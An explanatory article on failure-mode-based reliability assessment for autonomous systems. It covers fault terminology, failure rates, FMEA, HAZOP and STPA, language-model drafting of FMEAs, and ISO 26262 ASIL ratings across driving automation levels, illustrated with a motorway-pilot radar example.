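# Failure-mode-based reliability assessment and automation levels for autonomous systems

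## Faults, failures and failure modes

Failure-mode-based reliability assessment is a way of judging a technical system by the ways it can fail, how often each is likely to happen, and what follows when it does. Engineers developed it for weapons, aircraft and spacecraft, and now also use it for self-driving cars, robots and drones. For these machines, it overlaps with the subject of automation levels, which grade how much of a task a machine performs and how much it leaves to a person. The best-known scale, from the engineering society SAE International, covers road vehicles. The subjects overlap because somebody or something has to respond when a part fails, and a driving system's level depends largely on who or what that is.

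Suppose a motorway pilot, a system that steers, brakes and accelerates a car on motorways, is travelling at 110 km/h (30.6 metres per second) when its forward radar fails. The radar measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. The car has already driven 1,000 motorway hours without an incident, which is 110,000 km at this speed. This is a good record of nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its task when everything works and conditions match the design. But it is almost no evidence about the next five seconds, because the radar worked throughout those hours. Another 1,000 hours like them would not show how the pilot drives without radar either. The car's response now depends on whether its software detects the loss, whether a camera can stand in for the radar, and whether anyone is ready to take the wheel.

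### From fault to hazard

A fault is an abnormal condition in a part, in software or in a design that can lead to a failure. A cracked solder joint inside a car's radar is a fault, though it may have no effect for months. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls such a fault dormant, and active once it produces an error. It defines an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. In the radar, this could be a wrong number in the memory cell that should hold the distance to the car ahead. *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary for the main car safety standard from the software vendor Ansys, defines an error as a discrepancy between a measured or computed value and the true one. The wrong distance is an error under both definitions. Many such errors cause no failure because the next measurement overwrites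 the wrong number. If the radar outputs the wrong number, however, it has failed, because a failure is the event in which an item stops performing a function required of it.

Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure depends on which item is being considered. For the car as a whole, the radar's failure is a fault, which may in turn cause the car to fail. A pilot that can also measure distance with a camera may keep working correctly after the radar fails.

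Some writers use these terms in the reverse order. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) follows the reliability theorist Marvin Rausand, who defines a fault as the failed state that comes after a failure. In this usage, the radar fails first and then has a fault. The difference makes it confusing to read several papers together, but it is harmless once the reader knows about it.

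A failure mode is a way in which an item can fail. A radar, for example, can go silent, deliver its measurements late, freeze on the last value, send erratic data (called babbling), or report a plausible but wrong distance. Avižienis and colleagues classify such modes by whether the content or the timing is wrong, and by whether the system signals the failure to whoever depends on it. The detector that signals failures can itself fail, by raising a false alarm or missing a failure. If two controllers read the same radar, they may also receive different values, so that one brakes and the other does not.

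The failure mode can matter more than the fact of failure. Suppose two cars are travelling at 110 km/h, 60 m apart, and the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² just after the following car's radar fails. If the radar has frozen, the pilot's software still registers a steady gap of 60 m and does not slow the car. The real gap shrinks by ½ × 6 × t² and reaches zero after about 4.5 seconds, when the cars' speeds differ by about 97 km/h. If the radar instead goes silent, messages that should arrive many times a second stop arriving. If the software flags this within a tenth of a second, the car has travelled 3 m and can begin to slow before the car ahead has lost much speed. Silence is therefore the safer failure mode here, and a part designed to fail this way is called fail-silent.

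The consequence of a failure mode is its failure effect. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) has analysts trace effects at three levels. For the silent radar, the local effect is the missing distance signal, the effect at the next level is that the pilot can no longer keep its gap, and the end effect is that the car closes on whatever is in front of it. The procedure defines a single failure point as an item whose failure causes the system to fail, with no redundancy or alternative procedure to compensate, as would be the case for a radar that is the car's only means of measuring distance.

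A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. Driving at 110 km/h without a valid distance signal is a hazard even on an empty road, although the harm requires a second vehicle. Standards disagree about how broadly to define a hazard. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, compared six of them for the US road safety regulator. The US military's system-safety standard includes any real or potential condition that could lead to an accident, while ISO 26262 includes only potential sources of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Van Eikema Hommes objected that the narrower definition may miss unsafe interactions between systems when none of them has failed. This objection has more force for automated cars than for the electronics of 2016, because perception software can misread a scene even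 when every part is working (a functional insufficiency). The wider definition therefore seems safer to use.

### Random and systematic failures

The cracked joint leads to a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a given radar will crack, but across many thousands of radars the cracks occur at a fairly steady rate. A systematic failure is caused by a fault in the design, specification or code, so every copy has the fault and the failure recurs whenever the triggering conditions do. An example is a timer in the radar's software that overflows after a fixed number of hours without a restart. Replacing the radar fixes the cracked joint but does not prevent the overflow. Fitting two identical radars does not protect against it either, since both timers overflow at the same time if the car started them together.

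The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes software problems as deterministic, in that the same inputs always give the same result, and notes that software does not suffer wear or fatigue. These problems can still look random in service. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults left in large software are elusive because their triggers are rare combinations of internal state and outside requests that engineers struggle to reproduce. A garage's failure to find a fault is therefore weak evidence that the car's software has none.

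A reliability textbook's chapter, *Systematic Failures, Especially Software*, lists software, environmental factors, ambiguous specifications and timing constraints as causes of systematic failure that often dominate a system's failure rate. There is little reason to expect automated vehicles to be simpler than the systems the textbook covers. If the same pattern holds for them, an analysis of broken parts alone misses most failures. The Department of Defense's 1980 procedure excludes software entirely.

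### Reliability and safety

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. A warehouse robot that stops forty times a shift, whenever it is uncertain, is safe but unreliable, because it hurts nobody but gets little done. A motorway pilot that holds 110 km/h without interruption for years, even in fog, is unsafe but still counts as reliable if its specification doesn't mention fog. Improving one property can reduce the other. For example, making the robot stop less readily can improve its reliability but make it less safe.

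*System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (Tordeux, Julitz and colleagues, 2024) describes a fail-safe system as one that moves to a predefined safe state after a failure, even if this means halting operation entirely. The warehouse robot's safe state is standing still, which it reaches in a moment. A car that stops in a motorway lane is in the path of traffic moving at 110 km/h, and a drone that cuts its motors falls. After its radar fails, the motorway pilot therefore has to keep some of its functions running for many seconds to reach a place where stopping is safe. During that time, its safety depends on the reliability of the parts that still work.

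Driving automation has its own terms for this situation. The driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road in traffic. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which a system should be able to work; for the pilot it might be dry motorways up to 130 km/h. Fallback is the response, by a person or the system, to a failure or an exit from the ODD that prevents normal operation. The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that the vehicle should reach when a trip cannot or should not continue, ideally on the hard shoulder or beyond the next exit.

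### The constant failure rate

For random hardware failures the usual starting point is a single number, the failure rate λ. If a radar is working now, the probability that it fails within the next short interval dt is λ·dt. Write R(t) for its reliability in the numerical sense, the probability that it runs from time 0 to time t without failing. Over each short interval R loses the fraction λ·dt of itself, so dR/dt = −λR, and since R(0) = 1 the solution is

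R(t) = exp(−λt).

The average time to failure is the area under this curve, which equals 1/λ. Engineers call it the mean time between failures when the equipment is repaired and returned to service. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001) calls 1/λ the mean time to failure.

If the radar's failure rate λ is 0.0001 per hour, an illustrative round figure, its mean time between failures is 10,000 hours. Its reliability over one hour, meaning the probability that it runs that long without failing, is exp(−0.0001), or about 0.9999. Reliability falls to 0.990 over 100 hours, 0.905 over 1,000 hours and 0.368 over 10,000 hours. The mean time between failures is therefore not a guaranteed life, since about 63% of radars fail before reaching it.

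At this failure rate, nine in ten cars would complete 1,000 hours without losing the radar, so the car with 1,000 clean hours may never have shown how its software responds to that failure. If 10,000 such cars each drive for an hour a day, however, one of them loses its radar every day on average. A test team may therefore never see a failure that occurs regularly across the manufacturer's fleet.

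A constant failure rate implies that a radar that has survived 5,000 hours is exactly as likely to survive the next hour as a new one. This is false for hardware at the beginning and end of its life. NASA's *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* describes the usual pattern, the "bathtub curve", in which the rate is high at first because of weak components and unforeseen design flaws, stays level through the useful life, and rises as parts wear out. The exponential formula models the level period, where most systems spend most of their lives, according to the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. Engineers model the early and late periods with the Weibull distribution, a generalisation of the exponential that lets the rate fall or rise.

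This model fits software much less well. Software has no defective units to remove early and does not wear out. Its failures depend on operating conditions, so a rate measured on dry motorways may not hold in snow, and an update can change the rate for every car at once. Dividing software failures by hours driven still gives a useful average for a given version on a given mix of roads. But that average depends on the roads as much as on the software, and using it in exp(−λt) to predict reliability next winter assumes that conditions will resemble those in the test.

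### From missiles to cars and robots

Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, date technical reliability to just after the First World War, when people compared one-, two- and four-engine aeroplanes by accidents per flight hour. The mathematics owes more to the German V-1 missile of the Second World War. The first ten missiles all failed, exploding on the launch pad or coming down in the English Channel, despite high-quality parts. The developers called in the mathematician Robert Lusser, who found the reason. If a system works only when every component works, and the components fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs. A hundred components with a reliability of 0.99 each therefore give a system reliability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the components have constant failure rates, the system's failure rate is the sum of theirs.

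*Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* treats the 1957 report of AGREE, an American advisory group on electronic equipment, as the founding document of the discipline, and describes a shift in emphasis from components to whole systems over the next two decades. The demand came from missiles, crewed spaceflight and then nuclear power. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which works from each part's failure modes up to their effects on the system, developed over the same period. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, dates the method from 1949 but finds the literature inconsistent about both the year and the inventor. Some accounts credit Ford with creating it in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using it before then, and SAE International had published a civilian version, *Design Analysis Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality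 Analysis (FMECA)*, in 1967. In the foreword to its 1980 procedure, the US Department of Defense conceded that such analyses had done little to improve designs, chiefly because people carried them out too late and in isolation from the designers.

Cars first got a comprehensive standard of their own in November 2011, when ISO 26262 adapted IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, to passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. The second edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), added trucks, buses and motorcycles. It dropped the sentence that had explicitly excluded nominal performance from the first edition's scope, but it still dealt with the hazards that malfunctioning electronics can cause.

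Failure analysis carried over easily to automated driving. NHTSA (2018), the US road safety regulator, studied a generic system that keeps a car centred in its lane. It combined failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which identifies unsafe control actions, including those that occur when no part has failed, and derived five safety goals for the vehicle. Robotics has adopted failure analysis less evenly. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that inspects underground mines, where it has no GPS and may lose its signal. The drone's developers ran a hazard analysis and an analysis of dependent failures, much as a car maker would, and based the safety case on its ability to retrace its path and land by itself.

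In *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems*, Morozov, Fabarisov, Vock and their co-authors (2026) reviewed 95 papers and judged that industrial risk analysis lags behind the systems it has to assess. They found it unclear whether existing methods can capture the complex failure scenarios of AI-driven systems that change while they run.

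## Finding the ways a system can fail

Engineers can look for ways the motorway pilot could fail by starting from its parts, as FMEA does, from deviations in its functions, as a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) does, or from the commands its software gives, as STPA does. Chemical engineers devised HAZOP for process plants. The starting point affects which failures are easy to see and which are easy to miss.

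### Parts and their failure modes

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) breaks an FMEA into five steps. The analyst divides the system into components, assigns functions to each component, lists each function's failure modes with their causes and effects, rates the risk of each mode, and chooses countermeasures.

The pilot's radar has at least two functions. It measures the gap to the vehicle ahead, and it signals when dirt or ice has blocked its view. The table below shows one failure mode for each function, with illustrative ratings for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D) from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst.

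| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effects | Current controls | S | O | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the gap to the vehicle ahead | Output freezes on the last value | Software fault stops new measurements from reaching the output | Gap signal stays at 60 m; pilot does not slow; car hits a braking vehicle | Code review; bench test of the radar software under heavy load | 10 | 2 | 2 |
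| Signal a blocked sensor | False signal of blockage | Threshold for dirt set too low | Pilot refuses to start; driver has to drive manually | Road tests in rain and snow | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A full worksheet would add rows for missing, delayed and erratic data, and then do the same for the camera, the brakes and the computer. Each row records how a failure affects higher levels of the system, so engineers can trace a collision back to a line of code or trace a weak part forward to its consequences.

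In a design FMEA, the detection rating describes how likely reviews and tests are to find the cause of a failure before the car goes on sale, not whether the car will detect the failure on the road. The frozen radar gets a good rating of 2 because the bench test would probably expose the software fault. That rating doesn't show whether the car would detect a sensor freeze caused by a different fault in traffic.

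The severity of a failure depends on who is driving. Sulaman and colleagues analysed a driver-assistance system that uses a radar and a camera to warn of obstacles, and brakes if the driver does not react. They rated the severity of faulty radar and camera output at 3 out of 5, because the effect was that the driver received no warning. The same failure in the motorway pilot would deserve a 5, because the driver may not be watching the road. A manufacturer that reuses the same radar from a driver-assistance system in an automated one therefore has to redo the analysis.

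### Ranking the failure modes

A team can't fix every failure at once, so it ranks them. For decades the usual ranking was the risk priority number (RPN), the product of severity, occurrence and detection, which runs from 1 to 1,000. The frozen radar scores 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, and the false blockage scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A team working down the list would fix the false blockage first, even though it only annoys the driver and the frozen radar can cause a fatal collision.

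The ratings are ranks, so multiplying them does not give a quantity of risk. *Seviye 3 ve Seviye 4 Otonom Araçlarda FMEA Yöntemi Kullanılarak Risk Öncelik* (Güngör and Kurt, 2025) includes a typical occurrence scale. A rating of 2 stands for one failure in 150,000 and a rating of 4 for one in 2,000, so the rating doubles while the frequency rises 75-fold. Going from 5 to 10 also doubles the rating, but the frequency rises at least 200-fold, from one in 400 to more than one in two.

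Sulaman and colleagues found this problem in their own worksheet, which used scales from 1 to 5. An attacker posing as one of the car's sensors scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, the lowest of 21 rows and below a failed warning display at 18. They called the score misleading. Their detection ratings show another way such scores can go wrong. The printed scale gives high ratings to defects that tests will probably catch, but the worksheet gives them to defects that tests will probably miss.

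In 2019 the car industry associations of the United States and Germany, AIAG and VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the RPN, the product of the three ratings, with Action Priority tables. Much of the industry now uses them. The analyst looks up the three ratings in the tables to find a priority of High, Medium or Low. For a High priority, the team must improve the controls or record why the existing ones are adequate. For Medium it should do so, and for Low it could. The tables give most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. A mode rated 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 7 for detection gets High, although its RPN is only 140, while one rated 5, 6 and 6 gets Medium with an RPN of 180.

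The tables are an improvement, but they still rate the frozen radar Low at 10, 2 and 2, the same as the false blockage at 4, 4 and 4. Its priority rises to Medium only if the detection rating is 5 or 6, and to High from 7. The tables therefore stop the nuisance failure from outranking the lethal one, but a team that is too confident in its tests can still give the lethal one the lowest priority. The handbook also has a supplementary analysis for monitoring and system response, which rates how reliably the vehicle or driver notices a failure in use. That rating seems more useful for the motorway pilot. Neither ranking replaces the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which grades how strictly developers must meet a safety goal.

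### Guide words for functions and software

An FMEA worksheet has an empty column for failure modes, which the analyst must fill in. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* that teams often do this by brainstorming. The result therefore depends on who takes part. HAZOP instead gives the team a fixed set of guide words. According to Sulaman and colleagues, a leader and a team of five or six people usually do the work. They apply each guide word to a function, then ask what could cause the resulting deviation and what would follow from it.

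The next table applies five guide words to the function "brake to keep a safe gap". The distances assume a speed of 110 km/h and an intended deceleration of 6 m/s².

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No braking as the gap closes | Radar silent and no substitute | Collision with the vehicle ahead |
| More | Full braking where gentle braking would do | Software takes a bridge for a stopped lorry | Vehicle behind may hit the car |
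| Less | Braking at 3 m/s² | Software underestimates the grip of the road | Stopping distance doubles from 78 m to 156 m |
| Late | Braking starts one second late | Overloaded computer | Car travels another 31 m at full speed |
| Reverse | Car accelerates | Sign error in the closing speed | Gap closes faster than with no response |

An analyst listing the ways a radar can break might miss a sign error, because no part has broken. In *7FM Design for Functional Safety*, Lindland uses seven failure modes for automated vehicles: omitted, excessive, incomplete, erratic, biased, too late and too soon. "Biased" is a useful mode for radars. The forward radar in Lindland's worked example can be wrong by 1 degree to either side, which at 100 m shifts a vehicle's measured position by about 1.7 m, or roughly half a lane. That error could make the driving system brake for a lorry in the next lane or ignore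 the one in front.

Software can go wrong in more specific ways than these words suggest. Thieme, Mosleh and colleagues, in *Incorporating software failure in risk analysis*, merged eight earlier lists into a single taxonomy at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). They put the total at 29 failure modes, although their four groups add up to 28:

- Six modes concern the function itself, such as a skipped step.
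- Seven concern its interaction with other functions, such as calling the wrong one next.
- Four concern timing, such as output at the wrong rate.
- Eleven concern values, such as a frozen number or a wrong number that passes a validity check.

They left out crashes and hangs, which they regard as effects on the whole program, and memory failures, which they regard as causes. Keeping these apart helps an analyst avoid entering the same event three times. For the motorway pilot with the frozen radar, an analyst using the taxonomy would ask why the radar's software repeats a value and, separately, why the pilot's software accepts it.

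Thieme and colleagues tried the taxonomy on a program of about 1,000 lines that helps the operator of an underwater robot avoid collisions. One of its five main functions fetches the robot's position and other data twice a second. They made 36 entries for that function alone, without listing every wrong value it could return. At that rate, a motorway pilot with 500 functions of similar complexity would need 18,000 entries, too many for any team to examine carefully. The taxonomy is therefore most useful once engineers know which functions can cause an accident.

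### Unsafe commands

STPA identifies those functions by working down from accidents. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify the scenarios that lead to losses. For the motorway pilot, the loss is injury in a collision, and the hazard is driving too close to the vehicle ahead to stop in time.

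The control structure is a loop. The pilot's software is the controller. It commands the brakes and the engine, which change the car's speed and therefore the gap. The radar, camera and wheel-speed sensors send measurements back, and the software uses them to maintain a process model, which is its stored estimate of the gap, the closing speed and the condition of the sensors. It chooses its next command based on that estimate. The driver is a second controller, who can press either pedal.

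A command can be unsafe because it is missing, because it is wrong for the situation, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it ends too soon or lasts too long. Applied to braking, this gives at least four unsafe control actions:

- The software does not command braking when the gap is too short and closing.
- The software commands full braking when the lane ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind.
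- The software commands braking only when the car can no longer stop in the space left.
- The software releases the brakes while the car is still faster than the vehicle ahead.

The analyst then looks for causes around the loop. Some causes of missing braking, such as the frozen radar, would also appear in an FMEA. Others arise from parts working as designed. After the radar fails, the software might switch to the camera but keep the radar's last distance in its process model until the camera delivers a new one. In Lindland's braking system, the driver must be able to cancel emergency braking by accelerating, in order to escape. A startled driver who accidentally presses the wrong pedal would also cancel it, even with every part working to specification. Each cause leads to a requirement, such as clearing the stored distance whenever the software changes sensors.

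When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, the movement produced false touchdown signals, and the software shut down the descent engines 40 m above the surface. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, note that the false signals were expected but did not appear in the software requirements. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, explains the crash as an unsafe control action, switching off the thrusters in the air, caused by a process model that wrongly recorded the spacecraft as being on the ground.

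*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) gives this kind of interaction as the reason the robotaxi company uses STPA. Waymo also uses FMEA and fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident down to combinations of events), and it developed its own hazard analysis for the software that controls driving behaviour.

### Comparing what the methods find

Leveson and Thomas claim that in all the evaluations they know of, STPA found every cause that the older methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. However, Leveson developed the method, and studies by other researchers give it weaker support.

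In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students in three groups analyse the software of a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used a different method on each system. The students took 116 minutes on average with STPA, 94 with FMEA and 88 with fault trees. But STPA produced the most safety requirements, on average 44% of all those reported, compared with 33% for FMEA and 23% for fault trees.

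Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call this share "recall", but it does not measure how many of the real hazards the students found. The three shares add up to 1, which suggests that a requirement found with two methods counted twice. In the experiment, students using STPA wrote about 36% more requirements than students using FMEA, but only about 10% more per minute. The students had little experience with safety analysis, so the result may not hold for professionals.

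Sulaman and colleagues compared the methods on a single system, the radar-and-camera collision avoidance described above. One researcher had already applied STPA and found 22 hazards. A second, who had not reviewed those results, applied FMEA and found 21. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched 11 of the STPA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards each covered two FMEA hazards. The other eight FMEA hazards were missing from the STPA results, which contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do.

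Only the STPA analysis listed unnecessary braking, probably because its categories include commands given at the wrong moment. Only the FMEA listed the attacker posing as a measuring device and failures in switching between automatic and manual braking. Neither analysis listed a human error. Matching hazards between the two analyses took a good deal of judgement, however. The researchers counted "erroneous radar and camera" as an FMEA-only hazard and incorrect input from the object detection system as an STPA-only one, although these look like the same thing. Each method had one analyst, so some of the remaining differences may also come from the analysts rather than the methods.

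The evidence favours using both FMEA and STPA over choosing one. Thieme and colleagues cite research on ships that hold their position by computer, which found the two methods complementary. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2022) applies all four to automatic emergency braking and also discusses combining methods. A sensible order for the motorway pilot would be to use STPA first, to find the dangerous commands, and then FMEA on the parts and software functions behind them. Morozov and colleagues, whose review covers papers up to October 2025, conclude that the classical methods need extending with risk assessments that change as the system runs, simulated copies of the system, and deliberately injected faults. Unlike a worksheet, these additions would test whether the effects the analyst predicts actually occur.

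### Drafting by language models

An FMEA takes many hours of expert work, which makes it an attractive task for language models. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), a research roadmap for certifying car processors built on an open chip design, describes the equivalent analysis for chips as expensive and still largely done by hand in spreadsheets. It proposes that language models read the design documents and draft the worksheets, but describes the risk of invented content as unacceptable for certification if a model works alone. To address this, it proposes a database that links each requirement to its implementation, its tests and the relevant clause of ISO 26262, so that the model has to draw on recorded facts.

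That work presents a design without testing it. The most relevant measurements come from a related task, in which a language model wrote diagnostic reports on aircraft engine faults. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) compares reports written with and without access to an FMEA. Reports written without it covered 0.34 of the FMEA's causal chains, and those written with it covered 0.71. Access to the FMEA also cut the rate of invented content by 19.7%.

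The 0.34 is a rough guide to what a model might draft from general knowledge, about a third of what the engineers had listed. A prompt that asked for every failure mode would probably do better, since a diagnostic report doesn't need to be exhaustive, and a stronger model might too. The 0.71 means that the model's reports left out 29% of the chains even though it had them available, which suggests that engineers should check a draft for omissions as well as inventions. Because the measure compares the output with an existing FMEA, it gives no credit for genuine failure modes that the engineers overlooked, and an automated draft could help most by finding those.

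### Failures that nobody listed

A list of anticipated failures may omit many of the ways a new technology can fail. Younus and colleagues describe the search for failure modes as speculative when a system has no failure history. They add that FMEA often misses unexpected interactions between components.

Analysts can list the right failure mode in an FMEA and still badly misjudge how often it will occur and how well its control will work. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft battery whose maker expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Valves should have directed the smoke out of the aircraft, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them.

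STPA offers a partial answer, because there are far fewer unsafe commands than causes of them. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company whose anti-theft device disabled any car that moved with its engine off. On ferries in Washington state, the sea moved the parked cars, the devices disabled them, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks arrived. Few analysts would have thought of ferries, but asking when the command would be wrong leads directly to the case where the device disables a car that nobody is stealing. Letting the driver reset the device would have solved the problem on ferries and in situations that nobody had imagined.

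The same reasoning is useful in FMEA. Engineers cannot list every cause of a frozen radar, but checking the radar against the camera can catch the frozen value whatever the cause. This works as long as the unforeseen cause produces a foreseen failure mode and does not also affect the camera. The check would fail in heavy spray that blinds both sensors.

STPA also depends on the diagram that the analyst draws. If the diagram omits the stability control, which can also operate the brakes, nobody will ask when its commands are unsafe. Thomas has developed a more formal way of building scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. It should help them find causes missing from a control loop, but it is less clear how it would reveal that an entire loop is missing from the diagram.

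Field data can fill some of the remaining gaps. Sulaman and colleagues recommend updating the worksheet regularly, though Younus and colleagues report that companies often treat FMEA as a compliance exercise. Rare failures also take a long time to appear in field data. If each car drives for an hour a day, a failure that happens once in 10 million hours of driving would occur on average every 1,000 days in a fleet of 10,000 cars, and every ten days in a fleet of a million. In either fleet, the first occurrence may injure someone before anyone adds the failure to the list or recalls the cars.

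The list of failure modes also depends on what people record. Güngör and Kurt built an FMEA from 614 US crash reports on vehicles with Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which can perform the whole driving task within their ODD. The highest risk they found came from other drivers, whose mistakes are not failure modes of the automated vehicle. Crash reports seldom show what the software had computed, and they omit failures that didn't lead to a crash because the road was empty. If the motorway pilot logged each disagreement between its radar and its camera, its manufacturer could discover that the radar sometimes freezes without waiting for it to happen behind a braking car.

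## Rating a malfunction by the harm it could cause

Once engineers know that the pilot's radar can freeze, they have to decide how strictly to guard against it. For the electronics in road vehicles, they use the hazard analysis and risk assessment in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018). They consider a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate how serious the injuries could be (severity, S), how common the situation is (exposure, E), and how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm (controllability, C). Together, the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. A rating of QM (quality management), which is below A, means the manufacturer's ordinary quality processes are enough.

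None of these ratings describes how often the part breaks. Exposure measures how often a situation occurs, such as following another car on a motorway. The analysts assume the malfunction has happened and work out what harm it could cause. The resulting ASIL then determines how rare the malfunction has to be. A team can therefore do this analysis before anyone has designed the hardware, which is impossible with an FMEA's risk priority numbers.

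### From ratings to a safety goal

The percentages in this table come from the standard's guidance to analysts.

| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low | At least 99% of drivers avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of operating time | At least 90% avoid it |
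| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% of operating time | Fewer than 90% avoid it |
| 4 | (no such class) | Over 10% of operating time | (no such class) |

The standard lists the ASILs in a grid of 36 combinations, but each can also be found by adding the three class numbers. A total of 10, which only S3 with E4 and C3 reaches, gives ASIL D. A total of 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. If any class is zero, the event needs no ASIL.

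Suppose again that the radar freezes while the car is travelling at 110 km/h, 60 m behind another car that then brakes at 6 m/s². If nobody intervenes, the cars collide with a speed difference of about 97 km/h, so severity is S3. Many cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time following traffic on motorways, so exposure is E4. Controllability depends on how soon the driver brakes. Each second of delay uses up 30.6 m of the gap, so a driver who brakes as hard as the car ahead must start within about 2.0 seconds to avoid a collision.

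If at least 99% of drivers would manage that, the event is rated C1 and gets ASIL B. If at least 90% but fewer than 99% would, it is C2 and gets ASIL C, and below 90% it is C3 and gets ASIL D. The event might be rated C1 or C2 if drivers are watching the road, but it should be rated C3 if they are reading, as the pilot allows. The radar, its fault and the crash are the same in each case, but the ASIL is stricter when no attentive driver can step in.

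The analysts then turn the hazard into a safety goal that carries the ASIL, such as "keep enough distance to stop behind a braking vehicle, ASIL D". A safety goal describes what the vehicle must achieve but not which technology to use, so this one doesn't mention a second radar. If one goal covers several hazards, it takes the strictest of their ASILs. Engineers derive more detailed requirements from the goal, including deadlines. In this scenario, the pilot has the same two seconds as the driver to detect the frozen radar, switch to the camera and start braking.

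### The lane-centring study

The most detailed public example of how an ASIL changes with the automation level comes from lane-centring research that the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center carried out for NHTSA. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) brings together analyses of four systems: automated lane centring, electric power steering, steer-by-wire (steering through an electronic link instead of a mechanical one) and conventional hydraulic brakes. The steering and brake systems carry out the lane-centring system's commands.

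In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) listed 24 functions and applied seven HAZOP guide words to each, which produced 153 malfunctions. The calculation of steering torque, for example, could give too much torque, too little, or the right amount in the wrong direction. They judged that 113 of the malfunctions could lead to a hazard. STPA added 48 unsafe control actions, and the team merged the results of both methods into five vehicle-level hazards. They then traced the causes with a functional FMEA and the second stage of STPA, and wrote 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones.

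The team defined 48 driving situations by speed, type of road, whether the driver was manoeuvring, and whether pedestrians were present. They gave each hazard the highest ASIL it reached in any situation. In one example, lane centring steers too little at between 100 and 130 km/h on a divided highway, and the car hits a rigid object beside the road. With a disengaged driver, the team rated this S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. In another example, also rated ASIL D, a Level 3 system steers too much on an undivided highway and causes a head-on collision.

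On the SAE scale, a Level 1 system either steers or controls the speed, and a Level 2 system does both while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 system lets the driver look away but can request a takeover, and Levels 4 and 5 do not rely on a driver's response. Brewer and colleagues split Level 2 into two cases, because drivers who are supposed to watch the road often do not. They treated this as foreseeable misuse, which manufacturers have to consider under ISO 26262. The results fall into two groups:

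| Hazard | Level 1, and Level 2 with an engaged driver | Level 2 with a disengaged driver, and Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little steering, so the car leaves its lane | B | D |
| Too much steering, so the car leaves its lane | D | D |
| Unexpected loss of lane centring | B | D |
| Improper handover between driver and system | B | D (at Levels 4 and 5, only if a person can take over) |
| Interference with other vehicle systems | B | D |

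Too much steering is rated D at every level, presumably because the car can leave its lane before even an attentive driver reacts. For this rating, the team assumed no limit on the steering torque, but Becker and colleagues note that some systems limit it, for example to 3 newton-metres, so that the driver can overpower it. Such a limit might lower the rating at Level 1, but it would help much less at Level 3, where the driver may not be holding the wheel.

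The other four hazards rise from ASIL B to D because Brewer and colleagues assumed a rating of C3 for every case with a disengaged driver and for every system from Level 3 upwards. They did not measure how many drivers could recover, so the study is good evidence of how much the ASIL depends on controllability, but no evidence that C3 is the right rating. Kölbl and Leue also arrived at ASIL D for automated driving in *Automated Functional Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Systems*, but their result adds little support because they too assumed C3.

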